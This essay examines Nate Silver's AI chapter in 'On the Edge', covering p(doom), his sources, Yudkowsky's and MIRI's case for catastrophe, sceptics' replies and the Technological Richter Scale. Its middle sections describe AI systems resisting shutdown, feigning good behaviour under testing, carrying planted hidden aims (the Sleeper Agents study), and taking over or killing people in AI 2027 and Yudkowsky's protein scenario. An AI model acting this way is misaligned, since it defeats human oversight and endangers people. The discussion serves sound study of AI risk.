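# Nate Silver on AI catastrophe and p(doom) in On the Edge

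## The book, its AI chapter and the people Silver interviewed

*On the Edge* (2024), by the American statistician and poker player Nate Silver, is about people who take calculated risks for a living. Most of it covers poker, sports betting, venture capital and cryptocurrency. In a late chapter, "Termination", Silver asks how likely artificial intelligence is to destroy humanity or do damage on a similar scale. People in the field call a person's estimate of this probability their p(doom). Some use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control.

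Much of the worry is about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. A misaligned superintelligence would pursue other aims, and humans might be unable to stop it.

### A gambler who forecasts elections

Silver came to politics through poker. In the book's introduction, which accompanies WBUR's *Nate Silver talks risk in his new book 'On the Edge'* (2024), he says he played professionally from 2004 to 2007. Late in 2006, Congress passed a law that made it hard for online poker sites to process payments. Inexperienced players stayed away and the games got tougher. Silver had in effect lost his job, and he began to follow politics because he wanted the lawmakers responsible voted out. In 2008 he founded FiveThirtyEight, a website that used polls to estimate candidates'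 chances of winning.

On the eve of the 2016 presidential election he gave Hillary Clinton a 71 percent chance and Donald Trump 29 percent. Betting markets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nate Silver’s risky business*, put Trump at only 17 percent. Trump won, and many readers held the forecast against Silver, while gamblers who had used it were delighted. Their reason was expected value, the average result of a choice, which a gambler finds by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the products. Take a contract that costs 17 cents and pays a dollar if Trump wins. A buyer who trusts Silver's odds expects to gain 83 cents with probability 0.29 and to lose 17 cents with probability 0.71:

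0.29 × $0.83 − 0.71 × $0.17 = $0.12

Twelve cents on a stake of 17 is an expected return of about 71 percent. The Washington Examiner puts it at 74 percent and writes that bettors "earned" it, which confuses the expected return with the actual one. Anyone who bet on Trump that night got back nearly six times the stake, and would have lost it all had Clinton won. The bet was good regardless of the result if Trump's chance of winning was 29 percent, but one election can't show whether that estimate was right. The statistician's review *Uncertainty is unpleasant and we work hard to talk it away* (2024) gives the poker player's rule to "evaluate the strategy, not the play" in such cases.

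Silver writes that 2016 became a litmus test for who in his life belonged to his tribe, which he calls the River. Its members think in probabilities and look for bets with positive expected value. They include poker players, hedge-fund managers, startup founders and effective altruists, whose movement tries to calculate how to do the most good. They tend to be competitive and contrarian, and they are good at "decoupling", which means judging a claim apart from its context. The rival tribe is the Village, made up of people in government, much of the media and parts of academia. *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (Confino, 2024) quotes the book's description of their "distinctly left-of-center politics associated with the Democratic Party." Villagers see unrestrained capitalism in the River, while Riverians think the Village has let politics take over everything.

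The division into River and Village is rough, and Silver told Confino that both are small elites. Zvi Mowshowitz, who once worked in sports betting and now writes a newsletter about AI, accepts that both groups are real but points out that most people belong to neither. In *Book Review*, he adds a third group, the Wilderness, for Trump and his supporters. The omission matters less for the AI chapter, because the people who build advanced AI and the people who fear it most both come largely from the River. In Silver's account, the Village has mostly failed to take their dispute seriously.

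### How the chapter fits the book

Silver had planned to write mainly about gambling. According to Max Chafkin's Bloomberg Businessweek review, which Silver's publisher quotes, Silver widened the subject when he became convinced that gambling might explain risk-takers in other fields. The book has two parts, "Gambling" and "Risk". The second begins with chapters 5 to 8, whose subjects include Silicon Valley, cryptocurrency and effective altruism. "Chapter ∞. Termination" follows, and the last chapter is "Chapter 1776. Foundation".

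Silver's reasoning about both poker and extinction relies on expected value, in which a small probability of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. The Daily Economy's *Village and River at the Poker Table* quotes his view that society would be better off if people understood "the importance of low-probability, high-impact events." He applies the same idea to nuclear weapons. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Silver places them among the most important inventions of all time because they were the first with the potential to destroy humanity, even though they barely affect daily life in a protected country.

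Silver also draws a link to AI from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom he interviewed before and after its collapse in 2022. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. If a Riverian could do that much harm with a crypto exchange, Silver writes, "think about one with potentially civilization-altering technology like AI in their hands." In the AI chapter, he tries to think this through for readers who have heard of the debate but never followed it. Mowshowitz thinks Silver knows a good deal more than he included and wrote for people outside the River.

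### The interviews

Silver talked to **Sam Altman**, the chief executive of OpenAI, in mid-2022, some months before the company released ChatGPT. Silver later told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, that the timing was lucky because Altman knew how much progress OpenAI was making with its next models, which few outsiders did, and was less guarded than he later became. Silver concluded from the conversation that Altman reasons about AI explicitly in terms of expected value. In Silver's retelling, Altman thought a misaligned system could have catastrophic effects on civilisation, but he also expected AI to end global poverty and extend human lives, so he judged it worth the risk. Confino reports that in the book Altman thinks the upsides are too great not to gamble, and describes the naysayers as "people who want to be pessimistic because it makes them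 cool."

Silver told 80,000 Hours that he did not think Altman would stake the world on an even coin flip, though one of his sources thought Altman might accept a 90% chance of a good outcome and a 10% chance of a bad one. The 90/10 bet has positive expected value if the good outcome would add more than a ninth of the value that the bad one would destroy. At even odds, the good outcome would have to add more value than the bad one would destroy.

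Bankman-Fried would have taken the even flip. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would keep pressing a button with a 50 percent chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making it slightly more than twice as good. Each press has positive expected value, but after ten presses the chance that the world survives is one in 1,024. Silver objects, as a professional gambler would, that the rational course is to maximise returns while keeping the risk of ruin very low. He does not put Altman in the same class as Bankman-Fried. But a one in ten risk of ruin is not very low, so Silver's rule would seem to forbid the 90/10 flip as well, unless refusing to flip is also ruinous.

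Silver gave Altman credit for his frankness. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, observed that Bankman-Fried had deceived his depositors, whereas Altman says openly that AI could kill everyone, which gives other people a chance to intervene. Silver agreed. He said that critics who suspect talk of danger is good for business misread "this tribe of nerds", whose members are mostly truth-seeking. He also said that Altman's overly candid posts on Twitter made him trust Altman more. But speaking to Confino, he called Altman's reported search for $7 trillion to build AI chips "trollish" and put him "very much in that troll camp". That fits awkwardly with his trust in Altman's candour, because candour is harder to judge in someone who says outrageous things for effect.

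**Roon** is the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee with a large Twitter following, well known enough that Cowen asked Altman about him on stage in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz lists him among Silver's sources. The choice fits Silver's view of how AI companies work. Silver told 80,000 Hours that the engineers who build the models may really be in charge, since they can leave, and he spoke of their "silent votes". An employee who argues about AI in public offers some indication of what those engineers think, though hardly a representative one.

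**Ajeya Cotra** was then working on forecasts of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism. *Book review*, by a forecaster on the website LessWrong, reports that Silver praises her approach because it allows for a range of uncertain models of how AI might turn out.

**Scott Alexander** is a psychiatrist and essayist whose blog is a meeting place for the rationalists, a community that is devoted to better reasoning and has worried about AI for many years. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* counts him and Mowshowitz among the prominent bloggers on AI risk. Silver later told 80,000 Hours that Alexander and others had asked who could have foreseen that Bankman-Fried would be a once-in-a-generation fraud. Silver disagreed with them, because he thought that people who assess risks to civilisation should also have assessed the risk inside their own movement.

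**Oliver Habryka** ran the organisation behind LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. The book quotes a remark, which Silver credited to Habryka from memory, likening the effective altruism of 2022 to "the world's biggest trust bubble." The remark fit a view Silver already held. Poker players who trust too easily lose money, but effective altruists aren't corrected as quickly. Silver told 80,000 Hours that they still erred somewhat on the trusting side.

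**Eliezer Yudkowsky**, a founder of alignment research, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die," as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Silver listened to him fairly carefully and decided he was a bit too much of a hedgehog, forecasters' term for someone who explains everything by one big idea. On his podcast, Silver later interviewed Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky (Pushkin, *Society is betting on AI*).

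### Objections to the choice of sources

Mowshowitz, whom Silver interviewed but did not quote, calls these sources excellent. *Poker is Fun, AI is Intimidating*, a review in The Daily Economy, describes the book as an ill-constructed mess but the quotations as informative. The sources do come from a narrow group. Of the six people on Mowshowitz's list, which may not be complete, two worked at OpenAI and the other four moved in or near the effective altruist and rationalist communities. Silver told 80,000 Hours that it is "still a pretty small world", and that profiles of ten or twelve people would cover most of its intellectual history. People in such a small circle read one another's work, so their agreement about a danger is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

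Mowshowitz objects more sharply to Silver's account of OpenAI's history, saying Silver is "essentially buying Altman's party line". That history includes November 2023, when the company's board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Some of Altman's defenders blamed effective altruists on the board. Silver was more careful about this in the 80,000 Hours interview than Mowshowitz implies. He thought "EA coup" was probably the wrong label and that the causes were more mundane, namely a lack of transparency and internal struggles.

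Two books on OpenAI published in 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, both support the board's claim that Altman made meaningful governance impossible, according to Transformer's *Book Review*. Hao writes that he was trying to "cloud their visibility" so that the directors could never check him. This weakens Silver's reason for trusting Altman more than it weakens any date or detail in the chapter. A chief executive can speak frankly to the public about extinction and still hide information from his own directors, and outsiders can intervene, as Wiblin hoped, only if somebody close to the company knows what is going on.

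Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, objects to the book's whole approach. In a newsletter post about his Foreign Policy review, *‘On the Edge’ Puts Its Bets in the Wrong Places* (2024), Karpf writes that Silver celebrates the gambling economy, treats its winners as highly effective risk-takers, and has no notion of systemic risk, the danger that many private bets add up to a loss for people who never placed one. Publishers Weekly also complained of Silver's "blitheness" about a society built for gamblers. A book based on interviews with successful risk-takers is open to this charge because such books rarely cover people who took the same risks and lost.

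Karpf's criticism is mostly about casinos and sportsbooks, however, and it fits "Termination" less than any other part of the book. Extinction is the extreme case of a loss that falls on people who never chose the bet. Silver also understands how firms come to impose such risks on others. He explained to 80,000 Hours that firms expecting a government bailout will learn to take risks at everyone else's expense. Karpf's review does bring out a question that Altman's expected-value calculation leaves unanswered, which is who gave Altman the right to place the bet. Even when a bet's expected value is positive for humanity as a whole, that figure can rest on one company's estimate of the odds.

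Silver is not a doomer, but he is harshest on people who dismiss the danger. In a passage that Confino quotes, he writes that they are "ignorant of the scientific consensus, ignorant of the parameters of the debate", and incurious about humanity's habit of pushing technology to the edge. The LessWrong reviewer, who had argued about AI with other forecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk, agrees that expert opinion on AI is unlike the reaction to any earlier invention. But the *Book review* cautions that "consensus" may be too strong a word, because experts disagree about how likely AI is to go rogue, what form that would take, and even whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity.

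## The arguments for and against catastrophe

Yudkowsky has made the best-known argument that AI will kill everyone, and Silver gives it less room than a reader might expect. Mowshowitz found the book's discussion of existential risk "extremely abrupt and cut off", though he makes some allowance for the book's length and how much background its readers need. Silver spends a good deal of time on the opposite worry, that technology will stagnate without AI. Yudkowsky's full reasoning is in his own writing, chiefly *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He first posted the list in June 2022. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is a plainer version for general readers.

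### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues that AI will not stop at human ability. MIRI points to the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing to beating any human player in three days, without studying human games. Hardware gives machines other advantages. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. An AI that could do AI research might also improve itself, and each improvement would make the next one easier.

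According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012), more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so high ability would not bring good aims with it. The thesis implies only that a brilliant machine with terrible aims is possible. To show that one is likely, Yudkowsky also has to argue that developers can't choose what their systems aim at. Developers build a modern AI by running a training procedure that adjusts a huge network until its outputs score well, not by writing aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same good scores.

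MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them craving sugar and fat. Those cravings were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI could learn an aim that matches its developers' wishes during training but departs from them later. MIRI therefore thinks the problem goes beyond choosing the right goal, because nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably adopt a particular one.

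Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain resources and resist shutdown, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An AI can't finish its task if people switch it off or replace its goal, so a capable one would have reason to prevent both, even without a survival instinct or hatred of humans. The standard illustration is an AI that makes paperclips and has a use for the atoms in human bodies. Silver told 80,000 Hours that people sometimes take this "cheeky" thought experiment too literally. Its point is that a harmless goal can still put a powerful system in conflict with everyone else. MIRI's more down-to-earth example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about its opponent but works around every obstacle put in its way. Customers want the same persistence from an AI that runs long projects, so companies have a strong incentive to build it in.

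Engineers usually learn from their mistakes, but in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky argues that once an unaligned system is able to kill everyone, developers will not survive their first serious one. They therefore have to train a system while it is too weak to do much harm and hope that it still behaves well when it is stronger. Some faults may not show up until then. A system that can tell when people are testing it has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it.

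Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He says he would accept a powerful, useful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks current methods fall far short of even that standard.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene soon. That figure requires a lot of confidence. Suppose extinction follows only if all four claims hold, and take the probability of each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. To reach 90 percent, those probabilities have to average about 97 percent:

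0.974 × 0.974 × 0.974 × 0.974 ≈ 0.90

Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance of being true ends up with a 41 percent chance of catastrophe, which is less than half of MIRI's figure but still terrifying. To conclude that the danger is small, a sceptic has to reject at least one claim fairly firmly, because mild doubts about all of them aren't enough.

### Which step the sceptics reject

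Sceptics outside the AI industry mostly think superintelligence is too far off to worry about, according to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reviewer thinks these sceptics are too complacent. Many people inside the industry accept that superintelligence will arrive and become powerful, but expect to be able to give it good aims.

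In a blog post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". Bostrom's thesis could still be true of possible minds in general, but companies will build only a few of those minds. Systems that learn from human writing might, for example, pick up some human values along with their skills.

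The claim that there will be no second try depends on the assumption that a hostile superintelligence would win. Understanding AI's reviewer disputes that assumption, but accepts that developers can't make AI reliably follow instructions. Living things, wars and elections may be too complicated for anyone to predict by thought alone. At some point even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail. It would also start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were cleverer than Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, but the bomb gave power to the politicians.

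In Yudkowsky's example of how an AI could win, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins from them, then pays or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. He recalls in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that he has heard this less since the AI system AlphaFold 2. This is a fair answer to people who think that biology will always be too hard for computation. But predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a self-copying machine that works the first time, and the reviewer's point about experiments applies to every step in between.

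The reviewer also points out that humans could ask other AIs for help. Rival companies would probably have systems of similar ability within months, so the best AI would have to outwit humans advised by the second-best. This is a good argument if the second-best AI is on the humans' side. But the reviewer has already agreed that developers can't reliably make these systems follow instructions, and still expects developers to keep producing copies with whatever goals they need. The objection is stronger for someone who thinks alignment is at least partly solved.

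According to a review in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question deserves more attention. If AI abilities rise slowly, people may see smaller failures first and have time to respond. Asterisk reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether humans would die out as a result.

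### Silver's preference for several models

Silver objects to Yudkowsky's style of thinking, calling him too much of a hedgehog. According to The Daily Economy, the term comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who contrasted the hedgehog with the fox, which knows many things. Silver prefers Cotra's approach, which spreads belief over several models as a fox would.

This is also how Silver builds election forecasts. He told 80,000 Hours that when past cases are few, it makes sense to take several reasonable frameworks and average them. If two reasonable ways of setting up a model give radically different answers, the forecaster almost certainly has to find some average of the two. The same method works for AI. Imagine a forecaster who gives Yudkowsky's model a 20 percent chance of being right and thinks that doom is 95 percent likely if it is. The other models get the remaining 80 percent,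 and on those doom is 2 percent likely. The overall probability of doom is then:

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.206

These invented numbers show why a fox can be nearly as frightened as a hedgehog. This forecaster thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, but still puts doom at about 21 percent, almost all of it from Yudkowsky's model. If that model's weight drops from 20 percent to 2 percent, the total falls to about 4 percent. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the weight, and a general preference for foxes doesn't determine what that weight should be. If someone is a hedgehog, that is a reason to trust his confidence less, but it doesn't show which of his claims is false.

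Silver gave more specific reasons for lower risk in the same September 2024 interview. He thought progress in language models had slowed, and that a fast takeoff, in which AI races from roughly human ability to far beyond it, was "probably quite a bit less likely". Developers needed more and more computing power and were using up the text on the internet, so he thought that getting from near-human to superhuman ability was not a straightforward extrapolation and could take a lot longer. He added that he was trying not to put too much weight on his own intuition.

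A slower path would give people more chances to notice a dangerous system while they could still switch it off. But the point about text matters most if AI learns mainly by imitating people. AlphaGo Zero learned by practicing without human examples, which works well in Go because the rules are clear and every game has a winner. This kind of practice should also work in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers, but less well in politics or biology. The slowdown Silver described didn't last, so this part of his case is now weaker.

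### Soares on Silver's podcast

Silver returned to the argument in November 2025, when he and the writer Maria Konnikova interviewed Nate Soares on their podcast, *Risky Business*. Soares, the president of MIRI, was calling for a complete stop to AI development. Pushkin, the producer, acknowledged in its description that his warning could feel extreme when low-quality AI output was everywhere and the media were talking about a bubble. Silver and Konnikova asked Soares how he had reached his conclusion and what everyone else was missing.

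MIRI's written case addresses the idea that present-day AI is too clumsy to be dangerous. MIRI observes that people who say ChatGPT doesn't seem to pursue goals also tend to say it is bad at long projects, and thinks these are the same fact. Finishing a long project means persisting through obstacles, so systems should look more goal-directed as they get better at long projects. MIRI also argues that the first systems that try to deceive their testers will be bad at it, and that observers may therefore conclude too early that there is nothing to fear.

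MIRI cites "Sleeper Agents", a January 2024 paper from Anthropic, as evidence. Researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model kept them hidden during evaluation. The experiment shows that a hidden aim can survive testing, but not that ordinary training would produce one, since the researchers planted the aim themselves.

MIRI's prediction is useful because it could turn out wrong. If AI systems became excellent at long projects and people could still easily redirect them or switch them off, the link between competence and stubbornness would look weaker. But Yudkowsky's point about testing makes this evidence less reassuring, because a system waiting for a chance to resist control would behave just as well. Together, the two claims make his position hard to refute with evidence from systems that appear safe, which is a problem for his critics and for anyone deciding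 how much weight to give his view.

Soares's demand for a complete stop also follows from the argument. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that if the leading companies held back, less careful ones would catch up. He thought their restraint would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software halted worldwide.

### The claim of a scientific consensus

Silver says that people who dismiss the danger are ignoring a scientific consensus. The best evidence for such a consensus is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists signed it. MIRI notes that they included the three most cited living AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever.

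The sentence includes no probability or explanation of how extinction would happen, so two people could sign it and disagree about every step of Yudkowsky's argument. Peter McCluskey, the forecaster who reviewed the book on LessWrong, seems right to doubt the word "consensus". Even one expert can give very different estimates. MIRI quotes Hinton as calling a 10 percent chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50 percent. McCluskey, who himself expects AI to change the world enormously in about a decade, says he is disturbed by how much highly competent people disagree.

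Silver's charge is fair when applied to people who believe that no serious scientist is worried, but not to someone like Understanding AI's reviewer, who knows the argument well and rejects one part of it. There is broad agreement that the question deserves serious work, but very little agreement about the answer.

Silver told 80,000 Hours that he worries a little about groupthink among the people who study AI risk, and would like their teams to include people from more disciplines. He observed that films about aliens always have an anthropologist or a linguist. He also suggested recruiting more religious believers, because AI raises questions about consciousness.

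### Milder bad outcomes

Silver also fears futures in which nobody dies, including one he calls "hyper-commodified casino capitalism". In it, companies own everyone's data and use algorithms to work out the most that each customer will pay. If a traveller would pay up to $900 for a flight from New York to London that costs $600, the traveller gains $300 of what economists call consumer surplus. An airline that knew the traveller's limit could charge $900 and keep the difference. Silver expects companies to do this across the economy while nudging people in ways that are "subtly or not-so-subtly coercive". People with good intuition for what the algorithms are doing would benefit, and the rest would get "suckered in". He described this to 80,000 Hours as a catastrophic danger, though not an existential one.

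In the other future, humans give up their agency. AIs and a few chief executives might hold 90 percent of the world's decision-making capacity, while everybody else plays "cool video games" and has only a nominal say. Silver said this also worries him quite a bit.

Neither outcome depends on an AI escaping anyone's control. A pricing algorithm that charges a traveller as much as they will pay is doing what its owner wants, so it is aligned in the usual sense. Better alignment would not help the traveller and might make the algorithm more effective. Silver uses the casino here to depict a society going wrong, in which a few skilled players beat the house and most people lose to it, although Dave Karpf accused him of celebrating the gambling economy.

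Some people count a loss of agency as doom, so two people who agree completely about what AI is likely to do could still give very different p(doom) figures.

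## The Technological Richter Scale and the choice to continue

People who mean the same thing by doom may still expect very different amounts of change from AI, from a change on the scale of the internet to the end of human dominance on Earth. Silver invented the Technological Richter Scale to compare these expectations. It rates impact from 1 to 10. As on the earthquake scale that the physicist Charles Richter devised in 1935, each step up is a tenfold increase, and bigger events are rarer.

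### From Post-it notes to a new epoch

A 1 on the Technological Richter Scale is a half-formed thought in the shower. A 4 is an invention that somebody pays for, and a 5 is a commercial success that matters within its own category, like Cool Ranch Doritos. Levels 6 and up, which Mowshowitz quotes from the book, cover inventions with a wider effect on society.

| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples | Rough frequency |
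|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | On the short list for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) | Once a year |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of the decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) | Once a decade |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet | Once a century |
| 9 | Among the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | Once a millennium |
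| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking control from humans, or another kind of "technological singularity" | None given |

Silver gave the frequencies for levels 7 to 9 to 80,000 Hours, and the figure for level 6 follows from his tenfold rule. A singularity is technological change so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after. Humans might stay in charge through a singularity, so level 10 is not necessarily a catastrophe.

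Silver writes that a magnitude 7 earthquake is ten times more powerful than a magnitude 6. Ground motion does increase tenfold with each step, but the energy released increases about 32-fold, or roughly a thousandfold over two steps. The error matters little for his Technological Richter Scale, because nobody has an instrument for measuring a technology's impact.

The scale is less reliable at the top. If 10s are ten times rarer than 9s, they should occur about once every ten thousand years. Silver compares a 10 to the start of the Holocene, the present geological epoch, about twelve thousand years ago, when in his account humans became the dominant species. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay that borrows the scale, instead counts the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, some 300,000 years ago, as the only earlier 10. Nobody can learn much about the chance of another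 10 from a single earlier event, especially when people disagree about which event it was.

The book also charts how AI might turn out at each level, with outcomes ranging from extraordinarily good to very bad. At level 10, the outcome is either wonderful or terrible, with nothing in between, and Silver gives the two roughly even odds.

### Two questions inside p(doom)

With the scale and the chart together, a forecaster can work out p(doom) in two steps, first estimating how far AI will go and then how dangerous it would be at each level:

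p(doom) = the sum, over all levels, of P(AI peaks at that level) × P(doom if it does)

Take two people, with invented numbers. Both think doom is 50 percent likely if AI turns out to be a 10 and impossible otherwise. One gives a 10 a 2 percent chance, and the other gives it 60 percent:

0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

Two people could agree completely about how dangerous a 10 on the Technological Richter Scale would be, yet one could have a p(doom) of 1 percent and the other 30 percent. Debating alignment would not bring their estimates closer, because they disagree about whether AI will keep improving.

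Two people with the same p(doom) can also disagree about how likely a 10 is and how dangerous it would be. Someone who is sure of a 10 but thinks it only 10 percent likely to end in doom has a p(doom) of 10 percent. So does someone who gives a 10 a one in five chance and thinks it would end in doom half the time. If AI then improves so fast that a 10 looks certain, the first person's estimate stays at 10 percent and the second person's rises to 50. Silver's range of 2 to 20 percent, combined with even odds of doom at a 10, implies that he gives a 10 a 4 to 40 percent chance, assuming nothing less could cause doom.

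Both people also need to specify a time frame. In McCluskey's review, sceptics expect AI to reach at most an 8 "this century", but someone could expect at most an 8 in the next twenty years and a 10 by 2100.

Mowshowitz thinks the scale is useful enough to deserve its own post. Most of the sensible arguments he hears for why AI will turn out fine are really arguments that it won't reach 10. He would like people who hold this view to say so, and to add that they would be very worried about a 9 or above. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to saying that AI won't reach 10 in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They don't use Silver's scale, but they class AI with electricity and the internet, which are both 8s on it, and they reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species.

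### Where the scale runs into trouble

Mowshowitz's smallest complaint is that Silver puts blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, among the 7s. Blockchain lost badly to various 6s in polls Mowshowitz ran on Twitter, and he demoted it to a low 6 at best. He cites an estimate by the AI model Claude that microwave ovens have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, compared with a total market value of about $2 trillion for all cryptocurrencies. The two sums measure different things, but the comparison shows how much the scoring depends on taste. A wrong score for AI would matter much more to Silver's method than a wrong score for blockchain, and people have just as little to go on when they choose one.

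According to McCluskey, almost nobody expects AI to land between 8.5 and 9.5 over the next few decades. Sceptics say 8 at most and worriers say about 10. This gap is odd because 9s are supposed to be ten times as common as 10s on the scale. A forecaster who gives equal chances to an 8 and a 10 gets an average of 9, even though she doesn't expect a 9.

Mowshowitz explains the gap by arguing that an AI powerful enough to count as a 9 could probably help to build a superintelligence, so it would soon become a 10. He finds it hard even to imagine AI stopping in between. If he is right, the frequencies of past inventions are a poor guide to AI once it can do research, because an invention like the printing press could not design a better version of itself. In 2024 he thought that AI would become an 8 even if the models improved very little after GPT-4, because people would take years to make full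 use of what they already had.

Mowshowitz also thinks the chart is too pessimistic in the middle and too optimistic at the top. At 7 he would put the chance of a substantially good result above 90 percent, while at 10 he thinks the odds are clearly worse than even. His main reason for worry at 10 applies even if developers solve alignment and every AI does what its owner wants. Companies and countries that hand more decisions to their AIs would beat those that hold back, so everyone would come under pressure to hand over more. Humans could lose control of the future this way without any AI seizing it. To prevent this, people would have to agree on limits that each of them could gain by breaking. Mowshowitz admits that much of his remaining hope rests on the possibility that he is thinking about the problem wrongly.

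### Why Silver would not stop AI for good

Although Silver gives a 10 on the Technological Richter Scale even odds of turning out terribly, he doesn't want to stop AI development for good. In the book, as Wiblin summarised it for 80,000 Hours, Silver accepts that short pauses could be reasonable but thinks it would be selfish of people in rich countries to hold AI back for decades.

Silver defended continuing AI development mainly for the sake of poor countries. If everybody lived as well as Norwegians do, he said, he might agree to stop and concentrate on making human flourishing last, for instance through nuclear disarmament and defences against asteroids. But the world is very far from that, and he asked what right wealthy Westerners have to halt progress for everyone else just when they have it so good. Wiblin agreed that worse-off people stand to gain more from AI that goes well. Silver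 thought this was mostly true, but warned that AI can reward unexpected skills.

His other worry is that growth is already slowing. By most measures, he said, world GDP growth peaked in about the 1970s. Birth rates are falling, and countries may end up with many old people and too few workers to support them. These trends raise the economic cost of a long stop, but Norway became rich without advanced AI, and other countries could too, though more slowly.

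Silver also imagined a button that would stop AI development permanently. He said it was key to his argument that people would get another chance to press it in ten years. Pressing it now would give up all the benefits of AI, while waiting would let people see how the technology develops and still stop it later. A poker player who calls a small bet to see the next card reasons in much the same way. This reasoning fails if AI could cause human extinction before the second chance comes, because extinction is also permanent.

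A temporary pause would avoid both kinds of permanence. It would cost some years of benefits, after which people could decide again. Wiblin asked how long a delay would be worth accepting if it cut the risk of doom from, say, 20 percent to 15 percent. A rough calculation suggests that the answer could be quite long. If doom means the death of all eight billion people, five percentage points are worth 400 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths from its first day:

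400 million ÷ 30 million per year ≈ 13 years

On these numbers, any delay shorter than 13 years saves more lives than it loses. That fits Silver's view that a pause may be reasonable and a stop of several decades is not. But the calculation depends on the delay lowering the risk. If one country paused while its rivals continued, or if researchers learned nothing useful about safety in the meantime, people would lose the benefits and get little in return.

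Wiblin also argued that hardly anyone gets to make this choice. He thought American voters had some influence, as did a handful of people in the Chinese Communist Party and perhaps some British voters. People in Nigeria might want more caution or less, but they could do nothing about it. This is awkward for Silver, because his argument relies on what is good for people in poor countries, and nobody has asked them. He replied with an idea that had not made it into the book. It came from Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in November 2023, and would have randomly chosen citizens deliberate and decide, as a jury does. Silver said democracy is more robust than people assume. A global jury might well vote to go ahead, which would support his conclusion much better than his own guess about what poor people want.

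### AI 2027 and the missing politics

Silver was relaxed about waiting partly because he saw a slowdown in 2024, when he told 80,000 Hours that he expected "some plateaus or limits". Many people agreed with him. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, recalls press reports of slowing progress late that year. The AI critic Gary Marcus had already said in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, that deep learning was hitting a wall.

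By the following spring Silver was more impressed. In the Risky Business episode *Will AI Radically Change the World by 2027?* (2025), he and Konnikova discussed *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 predictions had held up well, co-wrote it with help from Scott Alexander. In the scenario, AIs take over AI research around 2027 and progress becomes extremely fast. The story then splits into two endings. In one, AIs that only pretended to share human aims kill nearly everyone with chemical agents and send drones after the survivors. In the other, alignment succeeds and AI makes people rich.

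Silver had commented on a draft and called the project amazing. He found the story convincing up to 2026. He said AI was already close to general intelligence if the term means doing most desk work competently, at levels from "competent intern to super genius".

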